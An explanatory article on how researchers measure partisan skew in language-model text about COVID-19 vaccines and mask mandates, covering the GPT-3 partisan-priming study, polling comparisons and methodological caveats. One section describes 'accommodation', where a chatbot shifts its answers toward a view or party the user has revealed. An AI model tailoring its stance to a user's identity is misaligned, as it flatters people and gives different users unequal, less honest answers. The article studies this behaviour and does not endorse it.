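# Partisan skew in language-model text about COVID-19 vaccines and mask mandates

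## What partisan skew means and why COVID-19 is a useful test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write political arguments for either American party. Partisan skew means that the positions, values or factual claims in such text differ systematically with political leaning. COVID-19 vaccines and mask mandates are convenient subjects for studying it because pollsters tracked how Democrats and Republicans divided over the disease almost from its arrival in the United States, and because arguments about it mix values with claims that can be checked against evidence.

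### How a model produces text

A user supplies an opening stretch of text, the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the step. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, picture the process as a single path through a branching tree. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities along the path:

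$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the worked example, the words in the most likely four-word continuation have probabilities of 0.339, 0.715, 0.958 and 0.578, which multiply to 13.4%. Even "important institution for democracy", which is also among the most likely continuations, has a probability below 0.1%.

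Each answer from a language model is one draw from an enormous range of possible answers. The same model, asked the same question about a mask mandate twice, may support the mandate the first time and oppose it the second, so a screenshot of a single answer is weak evidence of skew. A researcher has to run the prompt many times and count how many answers take each side. Even those counts are noisy. If 70 of 100 answers favor a mandate, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so a difference between 70 and 62 in two batches of that size could easily be chance. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word makes the answers repeat, but it hides how close the second most likely word was.

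Each of these draws depends on the prompt. A mechanism called self-attention adjusts the model's representation of each word to the words around it, which lets one model write in many different ways and lets the wording of the prompt bring out one of them. Continuations of an opening such as "I am a conservative Republican and I believe" differ systematically from continuations of the same opening with "liberal Democrat". Partisan priming means using such an opening to make the model continue in a party's voice.

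The kind of model that receives the prompt matters a good deal. A base model, such as the original GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2020, has learned only to predict the next word. An assistant model is a base model trained further, largely on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), to respond to requests instead of merely continuing them. This second stage also discourages offensive or controversial text. It may be the only reason an assistant model gives a bland answer about vaccine mandates, and the associations learned in the first stage may still be there. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that assistant models will still produce partisan rhetoric when prompted for it. The ratings are also a second possible source of political lean.

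### Stance, appeals and factual claims

A text can lean in more than one respect. Take a short invented paragraph in favor of a mask mandate:

> The county should keep requiring masks in stores *(stance: for the mandate)*. We owe it to neighbors who might not survive an infection *(appeal: safety)*. Masks reduce the spread of the virus indoors *(factual claim)*.

A text's stance is its position on a stated policy or claim, which can be for, against or neutral. An appeal is a value or concern used to support the stance, such as freedom, safety or trust in institutions. A factual claim is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false.

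A text's factual claims, stance and appeals can vary independently. "Masks do reduce the spread, but wearing one should be the customer's decision" keeps the original factual claim but opposes the mandate and appeals to freedom instead of safety. Another writer might support the mandate because it lets stores stay open, which keeps the original stance but changes the appeal. Democratic-voiced and Republican-voiced texts can differ in stance and appeals without either containing an error. If they disagree about how well masks work, at least one may be wrong, and medical evidence can help show which.

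A single remark can combine an appeal to values, a factual claim and a policy stance. *A Year of U.S. Public Opinion on the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Deane, Parker and Gramlich, 2021) quotes a 70-year-old Republican woman who complained of "being forced to wear a completely useless mask". "Forced" is an appeal to freedom and "useless" is a factual claim, but the stance against mandates is only implied, so anyone sorting such text has to decide how much to infer.

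### Three findings that share the name "political bias"

Someone who reports that a model is politically biased may have observed any of three behaviors. The model may have written partisan text because the prompt asked for a side. Its default text, written when the prompt names no side for the writer or the user, may lean one way. Or its answers may shift toward a view or identity the user has revealed, a behavior called accommodation.

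Some invented numbers show why evidence for one does not carry over to another. Suppose a base model opposes mask mandates in 80% of its texts when primed as a conservative Republican and in 10% when primed as a liberal Democrat. The 70-point gap is good evidence that the model has learned to associate party with stance. To get from there to the default text, treat the default as a blend of the two voices, where $w$ is the weight of the Republican one:

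$$\text{share opposed by default} = 0.8\,w + 0.1\,(1-w)$$

The share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, because the two primed figures don't determine $w$. This is also too simple, since plenty of text belongs to neither party. An assistant model's later training could push its default outside that range or replace it with refusals, meaning answers that take no position, including those that only list both sides. The inference also fails in the other direction, since a model that defaults to supporting mandates may write the opposing case very well when asked.

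Suppose a model opposes mandates in 45% of its default answers, which looks balanced. It might still oppose them in 70% of its answers to users who mention being Republican and 20% of its answers to users who mention being Democrats. Those rates average to 45% across equal numbers of each, and a test that never mentions the user's party would miss the shift. A model with a heavy default lean might instead give everyone the same answer.

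A base model treats "I am a conservative Republican" as the start of a document with a Republican author, so the continuation shows skew on request. In a chatbot, the same sentence describes the user, and the reply may show accommodation. Results from base models therefore need to be tested again on chatbots before anyone applies them there.

Requested skew is also hard to call a fault, because a model that writes a Republican speech when asked for one has followed instructions. A critic would have to show that it wrote a caricature, got facts wrong or served one party better than the other. Default skew fits the word "bias" better, but measuring it requires a baseline. A model that supports mask mandates 70% of the time is lopsided compared with an even split but may be close to public opinion. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, taken amid the conflicts over face mask requirements, 71%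 of registered voters supported mandatory masks in public places.

### How Americans divided

Kozlowski and colleagues describe the earliest surveys as showing relatively little partisan division over the virus, which is roughly right but depends on the question. On January 24–26, 2020, 38% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans were very concerned about the outbreak, according to Morning Consult's *One Year and 400,000 Deaths* (2021). In the first half of February, Gallup (2020) found that 30% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats were worried about themselves or their families being exposed. By March 2–13, the figures were 42% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. The February question had a different preamble, about deaths in Asia, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the preamble is unlikely to account for a swing that large.

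Other March surveys also found a partisan gap. In the week beginning March 10, 59% of Democrats and a third of Republicans saw the virus as a major threat to the health of the population, Deane and colleagues report, and that 26-point gap later grew to around 40 points. In *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 adults on March 20–23 about 38 behaviors, worries and policy preferences. After adjusting for age, income, education, state and other characteristics, they found that Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be avoiding contact with others and 12 points more likely to be self-quarantining. For nearly every behavior, the party gap was larger than the gap between college and high-school graduates or between families earning $150,000 and $50,000 a year. These are self-reports, and Gadarian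 and colleagues concede that partisans may have shaded their answers to fit their side.

Democrats and Republicans split over policy later than they did in their worry about the virus. In late March, broad majorities of both parties still supported closing schools and halting indoor dining, although Democrats already supported some measures more strongly, such as canceling public events. In early April, however, 81% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans were more concerned that states would lift restrictions too quickly than too slowly. The gap grew to 40 points by early May.

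The partisan gap in mask-wearing became very wide and then almost closed. In a Gallup survey of June 29 to July 5, 2020, 27% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats said they never wore a mask outside the home. Yam and Pasquini (2025) found in *Americans’ views on COVID-19 risk and the country’s response to health emergencies* that by October 2024 hardly anyone in either party wore one regularly, though the parties still disagreed about whether a sick person should. On mandates rather than habits, the YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 91% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported mandatory masks. A model that opposes mask mandates every time it speaks as a Republican gets the direction of the gap right but misrepresents the Republicans in that poll, just over half of whom supported mandates.

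The partisan gap on vaccines has been more durable. In September 2020, before any vaccine was available, 80% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said they would accept one, according to figures collected in *A Social Cognitive Theory Approach to Understanding Parental Attitudes and Intentions*. Four years later, 81% of Republicans said they would probably skip the updated shot, while 62% of Democrats had received it or planned to (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, *5 Years Later*, 2025). In the summer of 2025, the health-policy research organization KFF (2025) found that 70% of Democrats expected to get that fall's shot, while 59% of Republicans said "definitely not". But in a late October survey covered in Axios' *Changes to COVID shot guidance didn't sway public* (2025), 44% of Democrats did not want an updated shot either. In January 2026, KFF (2026) asked how confident people were in the safety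 of vaccines that the government had just dropped from its routine childhood schedule, and the parties differed most on the COVID-19 vaccine.

| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2020 | Always wear a mask outside the home | 61% | 24% | Gallup |
| 2022 | Wore a mask in stores all or most of the time | 42% | 14% | Yam and Pasquini |
| October 2024 | Wore a mask in stores all or most of the time | 6% | 2% | Yam and Pasquini |
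| October 2024 | Very or extremely important to mask in crowds when sick | 60% | 26% | Yam and Pasquini |
| October 2024 | Local pandemic restrictions should have been fewer | 15% | 62% | Tyson and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Do not want an updated COVID-19 shot | 44% | 83% | Axios |
| January 2026 | Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children | 79% | 28% | KFF |

The partisan gap varies by vaccine, so these figures should not be read as a division over vaccines in general. In January 2026 the gap was 51 points for COVID-19 vaccines, 30 for flu and 24 for hepatitis B, and in the fall KFF (2026) found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among partisans on both sides. Views on requiring vaccines also differ from views on the vaccines themselves. By March 2023 support for school requirements had fallen 12 points, almost entirely among Republicans, even though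 large shares of the public still thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks. A prompt that says only "vaccines" or only "mandates" may therefore concern a much smaller or larger divide than its writer has in mind.

Trust in institutions has changed the most. In 2023, 88% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable vaccine information. KFF found 70% and 51% after the change of administration, and 55% and 43% by early 2026 (KFF, 2026). Federal policy had meanwhile shifted toward recommending fewer childhood vaccines and leaving more decisions to individuals (KFF, *Midterm Election Update*, 2026). "Follow the CDC" was a recognizably Democratic appeal in 2021 and is much less so now. A model learns its associations from text written up to some date, so a fair comparison of its output with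 partisan opinion has to use opinion from roughly the same period.

### Why the split could have gone the other way

Kozlowski and colleagues explain why, before 2020, a student of political psychology would have had decent grounds to expect conservatives to favor strict pandemic measures more than liberals. A review by the psychologist John Jost linked conservatism to fear of death, aversion to threat, avoidance of uncertainty and a need for order. Other research tied it to a desire for purity and an aversion to contamination. People with those dispositions might well have demanded strict measures against a new contagious disease. Liberals had a long history of distrusting vaccines as unnatural and as products pushed by profit-driven drug companies, and conservatives had been readier to give up liberties for safety during the War on Terror. The split that actually emerged looks inevitable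 in hindsight because it matches those on gun control, health care and motorcycle helmets, where liberals tend to favor protection and government action while conservatives lean toward personal choice.

The Ebola outbreak of 2014 seemed to support this. That October, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats worried that they or a family member would be exposed. In a YouGov poll, 77% of Republicans and half of Democrats were at least somewhat worried about a possible epidemic in the United States.

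Ebola is weak evidence about conservative psychology, though. Two weeks before the Pew survey, the gap had been three points, and deep dispositions do not change in two weeks. Barack Obama was president at the time, and Republicans had much less confidence than Democrats that the federal government would prevent a major outbreak (42% versus 67%). In March 2020, with Donald Trump in office, Gallup found that 85% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats were confident in the government's handling of the coronavirus. Perhaps people worry more about a disease when the other party is in charge of stopping it.

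That explanation accounts better for how the COVID-19 gap opened than for why it lasted. After Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Democrats still worried more about the virus and wore masks more than Republicans did. In October 2024, when Biden was still president, 29% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health. Distrust of a president can also discourage vaccination, regardless of how it affects worry about the disease. Gadarian and colleagues cite research showing that Republicans were less likely to get the H1N1 flu vaccine under Obama.

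Two broader explanations remain. One is that the parties' older commitments on freedom, safety and trust in institutions would have divided their supporters in much the same way whatever politicians said. The other is that supporters took their positions from party leaders, who could have lined up differently. Polls cannot distinguish between these explanations because nearly every survey measured people who could already have heard their own side's position. The Trump administration was comparing the virus to seasonal flu as early as January 2020. The ideal evidence would be liberals' and conservatives' answers to questions about pandemic masks and vaccines from before the pandemic, but no pollster had reason to ask them then. A base model whose training text ends in October 2019, as GPT-3's does, can provide a rough substitute.

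## Prompting a pre-pandemic model to speak for each party

Kozlowski and colleagues had GPT-3, whose training text predates COVID-19, write about the pandemic as a liberal Democrat and as a conservative Republican. They wanted to know whether the two voices would disagree in the way the public later did. If so, the division was foreseeable from American political argument before any politician took a position on the virus.

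### The prompts

Each prompt had four parts:

1. Partisan priming. The conservative version starts "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", then expresses pride in voting for Donald Trump and calls the Democrats a disaster for the country. The liberal version swaps the labels and makes Hillary Clinton the candidate.
2. A sentence of background, which introduces the COVID-19 pandemic as "one of the biggest political issues" of recent times and mentions that a new coronavirus causes it.
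3. The issue. After the words "There is a lot of controversy around" comes one of 49 issues, such as whether students should need a COVID-19 vaccine before returning to school.
4. An opening for the model to finish, such as "I believe this is a".

The researchers chose that last part by trial and error. In pilot runs, a bare "I believe" often led to evasive answers, whereas "this is a" produced verdicts such as "terrible idea" or "great plan". They also tried multiple-choice answers, but these reproduced the parties' positions on well-established issues much less accurately than free text did.

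The priming is deliberately heavy, combining an ideology, a party and a candidate in one passage. Leaving out the candidate generally weakened the effects but rarely eliminated them.

The prompt given to GPT-3 describes the other party as a disaster, the pandemic as a big political issue and the policy as controversial. Text that begins like this usually goes on to take a side, so the experiment is poor evidence that the parties would divide over a pandemic, though it can indicate which way they would divide if they did.

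Kozlowski and colleagues wrote 179 wordings of the 49 issues, to test particular words and to avoid depending on any one phrasing. They combined each wording with each of the two primings, which made 358 prompts. GPT-3 completed each prompt 500 times, for a total of 179,000 completions.

### Turning text into a score

That is too much text to sort by hand, so the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in exactly the same direction. For most issues, the score of a completion $c$ was

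$$s(c)=\cos(c,\text{“good idea”})-\cos(c,\text{“bad idea”})$$

Other issues called for other pairs of phrases, such as "mandatory" and "optional" or "effective" and "ineffective".

In an example with invented numbers, the model completes a conservative-voiced prompt about a mask mandate with "terrible idea that takes away our rights". That completion has a similarity of 0.81 to "good idea" and 0.89 to "bad idea", so it scores −0.08. The model completes a liberal-voiced prompt with "sensible way to protect people", which has similarities of 0.86 and 0.81 and so scores +0.05.

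For each wording, the researchers then ran a regression of the scores on the priming:

$$s_i=\alpha+\beta L_i+\varepsilon_i$$

$L_i$ is 1 if completion $i$ came from the liberal prompt and 0 if it came from the conservative one, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the priming does not explain. With a single yes-or-no predictor, $\alpha$ is the average conservative score and $\beta$ is the liberal average minus the conservative average. If the 500 liberal completions average 0.03 and the 500 conservative ones average −0.02, $\beta$ is 0.05. A forecast counted as correct when $\beta$ was in the same direction as the partisan gap in real surveys from Gadarian and colleagues and from Gallup.

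This method takes little effort and is consistent, but its scores can reflect vocabulary as well as stance. For some completions, the researchers averaged two phrases at each end of the scale, with "good idea" and "personal choice" at one end and "bad idea" and "public health issue" at the other. Someone who calls masks a public health issue hasn't clearly taken a position, yet the phrase moves the score. If liberal-voiced text uses that phrase more often, part of $\beta$ on those issues reflects word choice.

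The significance tests show only that the gap between the two sets of completions is unlikely to be due to random variation in sampling. A researcher can reduce that variation as far as the budget allows by generating more text, but a thousand completions from one model are not equivalent to a thousand survey respondents.

### The check on older issues

Before turning to the pandemic, Kozlowski and colleagues tested the method on 37 questions that Americans were already debating in 2019, across ten subjects including abortion, immigration, gun control and climate change. For 35 of the questions, most wordings reproduced the real partisan gap. Of the other two, one showed a reversed gap in two of its four wordings, and one showed no gap.

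Partisan priming had worked well in an earlier study. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 predict the votes of people in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. For the 2016 election, its predictions matched 87% of reported votes, and 97% among strong partisans. But high agreement can overstate a model's predictive skill when a group votes almost uniformly. GPT-3 matched 95% of liberals' votes, but nearly every liberal voted for Clinton, so always guessing Clinton would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.25 for liberals. Together with the 95% agreement, that implies chance agreement of about 93%.

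GPT-3's success on abortion and guns may not carry over to a new virus. Its training text was full of partisan argument about the older issues, and Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that pandemic questions required the model to go beyond that text. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this general strategy "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model resembles people on some questions and then use it as a stand-in for them on others. *Validating language models as study participants* explains that this isn't enough, because even a model with small errors on average can distort a comparison if its errors are related to the characteristic under study, which here is party.

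The remedy proposed there is to collect some human answers to the same questions and use them to correct the model's. Nobody can now survey the public of 2019, so this won't work directly for COVID-19. It could work for an earlier unexpected outbreak. Researchers could ask a model with a training cutoff before 2014 about Ebola and compare its answers with polls from 2014.

Tests on new material are rare, and their results are mixed. In *Position*, a review of attempts to simulate people with language models, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified only three such tests, including the COVID-19 study. In another, GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished survey experiments very well. In the third, models did badly at estimating what shoppers would pay for unfamiliar features such as unusual toothpaste flavors.

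### What the model got right and wrong

On the main questions about vaccines and masks, GPT-3 gave more favorable answers when prompted to speak as a liberal than as a conservative. Democrats later turned out to be more favorable than Republicans, too. The table shows selected results from Kozlowski and colleagues.

| Issue | Voice that favored or agreed more | Same direction as surveys? |
|---|---|---|
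| Getting vaccinated | Liberal | Yes |
| Vaccine mandate | Liberal, in three of four wordings | Yes |
| Letting government workers or students opt out of vaccination | Conservative | Yes |
| Proof of vaccination for planes, bars and restaurants | Conservative | No |
| Mask mandate | Liberal | Yes |
| Masks are effective | No significant difference | No |
| Closing bars and restaurants | Liberal | Yes |
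| Keeping schools open | Liberal | No |
| Switching to remote schooling | Liberal | Yes |
| Banning visitors from countries with outbreaks | Conservative | Yes |
| The CDC is exaggerating the danger | Conservative | Yes |
| The virus is dangerous | Conservative | No |

The failure on proof of vaccination is the most awkward because the model got similar requirements right. The error persisted when the prompt instead asked about "allowing unvaccinated people" to fly or enter bars and restaurants, and the liberal voice was the more permissive one. Perhaps, in text from before 2020, showing documents at an airport was more closely associated with border control and security screening than with medicine. If that guess is right, the model went wrong on a new issue by treating it like the wrong older issue.

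On schools, the liberal voice was more favorable both to keeping them open and to closing them and teaching online. Those positions conflict, so the scores can't both reflect a view about schools. Liberal-voiced text may simply have been warmer toward whatever the prompt proposed. Similarly, after the opening "I believe that", the liberal voice was more favorable both to keeping businesses open and to stopping international travel. But general warmth can't explain the main results on masks and vaccines, because the researchers also asked about ending those mandates, and it was the conservative voice that approved. Any test of this kind should include opposing proposals.

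GPT-3 also predicted that conservatives would worry more about the virus than liberals, even though it was more likely to accuse the CDC of exaggerating when it spoke as a conservative. The reasons it generated suggest that liberals' trust in government and science may have reassured them. Whether this forecast was wrong depends partly on the date, since Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats in Gallup's February 2020 survey, though that small gap may be noise. Still, a forecast from 2019 might reasonably be compared with the earliest surveys, before most people had heard much from their party's leaders, and this forecast would look more accurate by that comparison.

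Finally, the two voices didn't differ significantly on whether masks slow the spread of the virus, even though they differed on mandates. In these completions, the partisan skew was in stance and did not extend to the factual claim. (Some of the reasons given against mandates did question whether masks work.)

### How wording changed the answers

Small changes to a prompt sometimes affected the answers as much as changing the party did. In the check on older issues, asking for the speaker's "stance" almost always produced answers near the middle of the scale, while asking for an "opinion" produced more partisan ones. Someone who used only "stance" might have concluded that GPT-3 had learned little about party differences.

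Replacing "mandate" with "requirement" narrowed some of the gaps on vaccines but did not reverse them. Republicans had spent much of the previous decade attacking the "individual mandate" to buy health insurance, so the word may have carried a partisan association that "requirement" did not. On schools, the conservative voice was more favorable to "allowing students to return to school without getting the vaccine", but the two voices did not differ significantly on "opening schools without a vaccine requirement", which is almost the same policy.

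The question about the virus's origin is the clearest example. The model gave similar answers as a liberal and as a conservative when the prompt asked only whether the virus came from a laboratory or a wild animal. When the prompt also mentioned that the virus had originated "in China", the model became more likely to choose the laboratory as a conservative. It seems to have associated conservatives with suspicion of China, and to have applied that suspicion to the virus once the prompt mentioned China.

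Other changes in wording made little difference. "Letting individuals choose" whether to wear a mask produced about the same gap as "letting people decide", and the liberal voice was more willing to be vaccinated whether the stated purpose was to stop the spread or to protect oneself. It would be hard to predict which changes are harmless, which is the best argument for using many wordings, as Kozlowski and colleagues did.

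### How impressive is an 84% match?

Overall, the simulated partisan gaps ran in the same direction as the observed ones in 84% of cases. That could be 41 of the 49 issues (83.7%) or 150 of the 179 wordings (83.8%). Counting issues is the more cautious reading, because several wordings of one issue are nearly the same question.

If each forecast were a coin flip, the model would get 24.5 of 49 issues right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the probability of getting 41 or more right would be about one in a million. But forecasts on related issues are not independent. If a model associates liberals with requiring masks in stores, it will almost certainly associate them with requiring masks in schools, so the second correct answer adds little evidence. If, for illustration, the 49 issues amounted to ten independent questions and the model got eight right, coin flips would do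 at least that well 5.5% of the time.

Kozlowski and colleagues ran several tests, including multilevel models, which can account for answers that belong to the same group. In every test, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in a thousand.

A coin flip is a weak baseline, though. Democrats took the more cautious side in nearly all the surveys, so the rule "liberals favor caution" would probably have scored at least as well as GPT-3. The opposite rule, which older research on conservative psychology supported, would have got almost everything wrong. Much of what the experiment shows is therefore that GPT-3's answers followed the first rule rather than the second, which is informative but shouldn't count as 41 separate successes.

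The prompts also relied on hindsight. GPT-3 had no information about 2020, but the people who wrote its prompts knew which measures would become controversial and what people would call them. A researcher making a forecast in 2019 would have had to guess which measures to ask about, as well as the answers.

Kozlowski and colleagues submitted the paper as a preprint in May 2024 and have not posted a revised version. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) still cites it as a preprint, and there seems to be no published replication. *Simulating Subjects* (Kozlowski and Evans, 2025) sets out a general method for this kind of research and describes nine characteristics of language models that are likely to make simulated people unrealistic. One of these, atemporality, applies directly to the earlier experiment. GPT-3 was trained on text written up to 2019, not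 just in 2019, so it may combine liberal and conservative arguments from several decades into a single voice.

### Direction, size and the model's own lean

Even when the model's partisan gap runs in the same direction as the gap in surveys, their sizes can't be compared, because surveys measure the gap in percentage points of people and $\beta$ is a difference in similarity scores. A $\beta$ of 0.05 on mask mandates could mean that liberal-voiced text supports them far more often, or that it supports them equally often in warmer language. $\beta$ also doesn't measure either party's level of support. A model whose conservative voice never supported mask mandates would pass the test, even though a narrow majority of Republicans supported them in the YouGov poll.

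Anthis and colleagues, who include Kozlowski and Evans, therefore overstate the result when they write that the simulated liberals and conservatives "came up with the same views that emerged in reality". The experiment supports a narrower claim about which side was more favorable on most issues.

A model may get the size of the partisan gap wrong. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that some models trained on human feedback tend to give only the dominant view of certain groups, with approval of Joe Biden above 99% in one example. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, also found evidence of "exaggerated extremism" in ChatGPT's simulated survey answers. Both results concern assistant models, so GPT-3 may not exaggerate as much. But it was primed with a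 description of a committed partisan who despises the other party, and many real Republicans and Democrats would never describe themselves that way.

Newer assistant models have a related weakness on vaccines. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared individual people's answers about vaccine safety with the answers that three models predicted for them. All three made larger errors for Republicans:

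| Model | Average error, Democrats | Average error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 |

When the researchers considered six characteristics together, party was the only one associated with larger errors in every model. The difference between the parties was greatest for the model whose predictions had shifted furthest toward skepticism. Such a model could easily pass a test of which party is more skeptical, because overstating Republicans' skepticism widens a real gap without reversing it.

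The GPT-3 experiment also leaves open which side the model would favor by default. Suppose GPT-3 leaned toward mask mandates whatever voice it was using, which raised every score by some amount $k$. The lean would disappear from the comparison:

$$(\bar{s}_L+k)-(\bar{s}_C+k)=\bar{s}_L-\bar{s}_C=\beta$$

Here $\bar{s}_L$ and $\bar{s}_C$ are the average liberal and conservative scores. Every prompt included either the liberal or the conservative priming, so there was no unprimed text for comparison, and the results show only what GPT-3 associates with each party.

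### Did ideology or party leaders create the divide?

Kozlowski and colleagues conclude from their results that the ideologies of 2019 shaped the public's response to COVID-19. They accept that events could have gone differently and that Trump's early statements may have helped set the pattern, but they argue that those statements fitted an attitude his supporters already had. They suggest that even a weak initial tilt could have grown as politicians and the public reinforced one another.

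On the rival view, party leaders bundle positions to build coalitions, and loyal supporters then adopt the bundle. If that is right, nobody could have predicted the partisan split on a new issue before the leaders spoke. *Partisan Divergence in Fertility Change Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* recounts how Trump repeatedly said that the virus would disappear and right-leaning media played it down, while Democrats and left-leaning media described a large-scale crisis. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the messenger matters. *Correlates of COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors before and after Vaccination Availability* cites a study in which a message promoting social distancing gained conservatives' trust when a Republican delivered it.

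Language models can supply evidence for this side too. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) adapted models to the output of particular news sites, television channels and radio shows. These models predicted how each audience answered survey questions about COVID-19, and were more accurate for people who followed the media closely. This is consistent with audiences picking up their opinions from the media, although people also choose media that already suit them.

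Canada provides a rough comparison because its parties had different leaders. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites research finding that Liberal supporters there complied with COVID-19 guidelines more than supporters of the Conservatives or the populist People's Party. A similar split under different leaders is some evidence for ideology as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence because Canadians also follow American news.

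Both explanations can be partly right. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* attributes the divide to differences in values between the parties, which conflicting messages from leaders then reinforced. The GPT-3 experiment fits this account well and is decent evidence against the strongest version of the party-leader view, in which the parties' positions on masks and vaccines were still completely undetermined in January 2020.

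This result is much weaker evidence that ideology came first. The October 2019 cutoff excludes what leaders said about COVID-19, but the training text still contains years of their messages about regulation, health insurance and federal agencies. If conservative-voiced text opposes a mask mandate because Republican politicians had long campaigned against a different mandate, then party leaders still shaped the answer, but before the pandemic. The priming also names Trump and Clinton, and the gaps generally shrank without their names. The names may bring in the leaders' own positions, or they may just make the speaker's party clearer.

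A series of models with successive cutoffs would allow a better test, and Kozlowski and colleagues urged researchers to build them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two such series that now exist. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small English-language models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Someone could give the same mask and vaccine prompts to the 2012, 2019 and 2021 versions. If long-standing ideology produced the partisan gap, most of it should appear in the 2012 version. A gap that first appears in 2019 would suggest that the politics of the 2010s produced it, and one that first appears in 2021 would suggest that party leaders did so during the pandemic. If an early version showed no gap, however, the result would be hard to interpret, because a small model may be unable to write convincingly for either party.

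## Sorting the reasons each side is given

A stance score shows which voice favored a mask mandate more, but not why. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 give reasons for its answers to three questions. The liberal and conservative voices had differed especially strongly on two of them, whether to get vaccinated and whether to have a mask mandate. The third was whether the virus was something to fear, where GPT-3 had wrongly made conservatives the more fearful side.

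### Collecting and grouping the reasons

The researchers took answers that GPT-3 had already written, each limited to one sentence. They added each answer to its original prompt, followed it with the words "This is because" and had the model generate three continuations. Other wordings of the added phrase produced similar reasons.

With 500 answers in each voice and three reasons per answer, there are 3,000 reasons per question and 9,000 for the three questions. Elsewhere in the paper the total is "more than 4,500", and the main text doesn't reconcile the two figures. Half as many answers per question would give 4,500, but that explanation is a guess. Three reasons for one answer probably resemble each other, so they carry less information than reasons for three separate answers. If their correlation were 0.5, 3,000 reasons would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

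To sort the reasons, the researchers turned each into an embedding, as they had when scoring stance. They kept reasons for supporting answers apart from reasons for opposing ones. This was sensible, because "masks stop the virus" and "masks don't stop the virus" share most of their words and can have very similar embeddings. Within each set they used k-means clustering, which works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ center points among the embeddings.
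2. The algorithm assigns each reason to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average of the reasons assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The aim is to make the total squared distance between the reasons and their centers small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of one reason, $C_j$ is the $j$th group and $\mu_j$ is its center. The algorithm has no preset themes, so a theme such as freedom or safety emerges only if texts about it have similar embeddings.

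The smallest achievable total keeps shrinking as $k$ grows, so the researchers couldn't choose the number of groups by minimizing it. They consulted three standard measures of how compact and well separated the groups were, but made the final choice by hand, partly based on how easy the groups were to interpret. They chose three to five groups for each side of each question. They then showed GPT-4 100 random reasons from each group and asked for labels that captured each group's main theme and distinguished it from the others.

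### Reasons for and against vaccination

On each side, the groups below run from more conservative to more liberal.

| Position | Reason | Partisan make-up | Example or gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Personal and societal responsibility | Slight conservative majority | Americans "have a duty to protect themselves and their families" |
| For | Trust in science and government | Liberal majority | "I have a lot of trust in the government" |
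| For | Weighing risks and benefits | Liberal majority | The vaccine has risks, but the virus is much riskier |
| For | Fear of the disease's impact | Most liberal | The virus endangers the speaker and the public |
| Against | Distrust of government and drug companies | Most conservative | "the CDC and the FDA have been feeding us lies about the vaccine" |
| Against | Personal freedom and skepticism | Second most conservative | "the right to choose what you put into your body" |
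| Against | Side effects | More liberal than the two above | "I believe the vaccine is unsafe" |
| Against | Safety and efficacy concerns | Liberal majority | "there are no guarantees that it will work" |

Trust in institutions was a mostly liberal reason for getting vaccinated, and distrust of them was the most conservative reason for refusing. Worries about the vaccine itself did not lean consistently liberal or conservative. Kozlowski and colleagues infer that GPT-3 did not link conservatives to refusal simply through "anti-vax" sentiment.

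The liberal majority among safety worries seems to conflict with surveys from the time. Koong, McDermott and Kaplan (2023) analyzed two surveys of 1,000 respondents, from August and December 2020, and found that liberals were the least likely to believe that the vaccine had undisclosed harmful effects. Part of the conflict may come from the word "undisclosed". Someone who thinks officials are hiding the harms distrusts the officials as well as the vaccine, and in the GPT-3 experiment that remark could easily have been sorted into the distrust group. A person can also believe that a vaccine is dangerous and still give freedom as the main reason for refusing it. But GPT-3 may simply have been wrong, drawing on liberals' older suspicion of vaccines.

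One example in the freedom group ends "I am against the government mandating that everyone have this vaccine", although the question was whether the speaker would get vaccinated. Someone can oppose a mandate and still get the shot, so some of this group's conservative lean may reflect views on mandates rather than on getting vaccinated.

### Reasons for and against mask mandates

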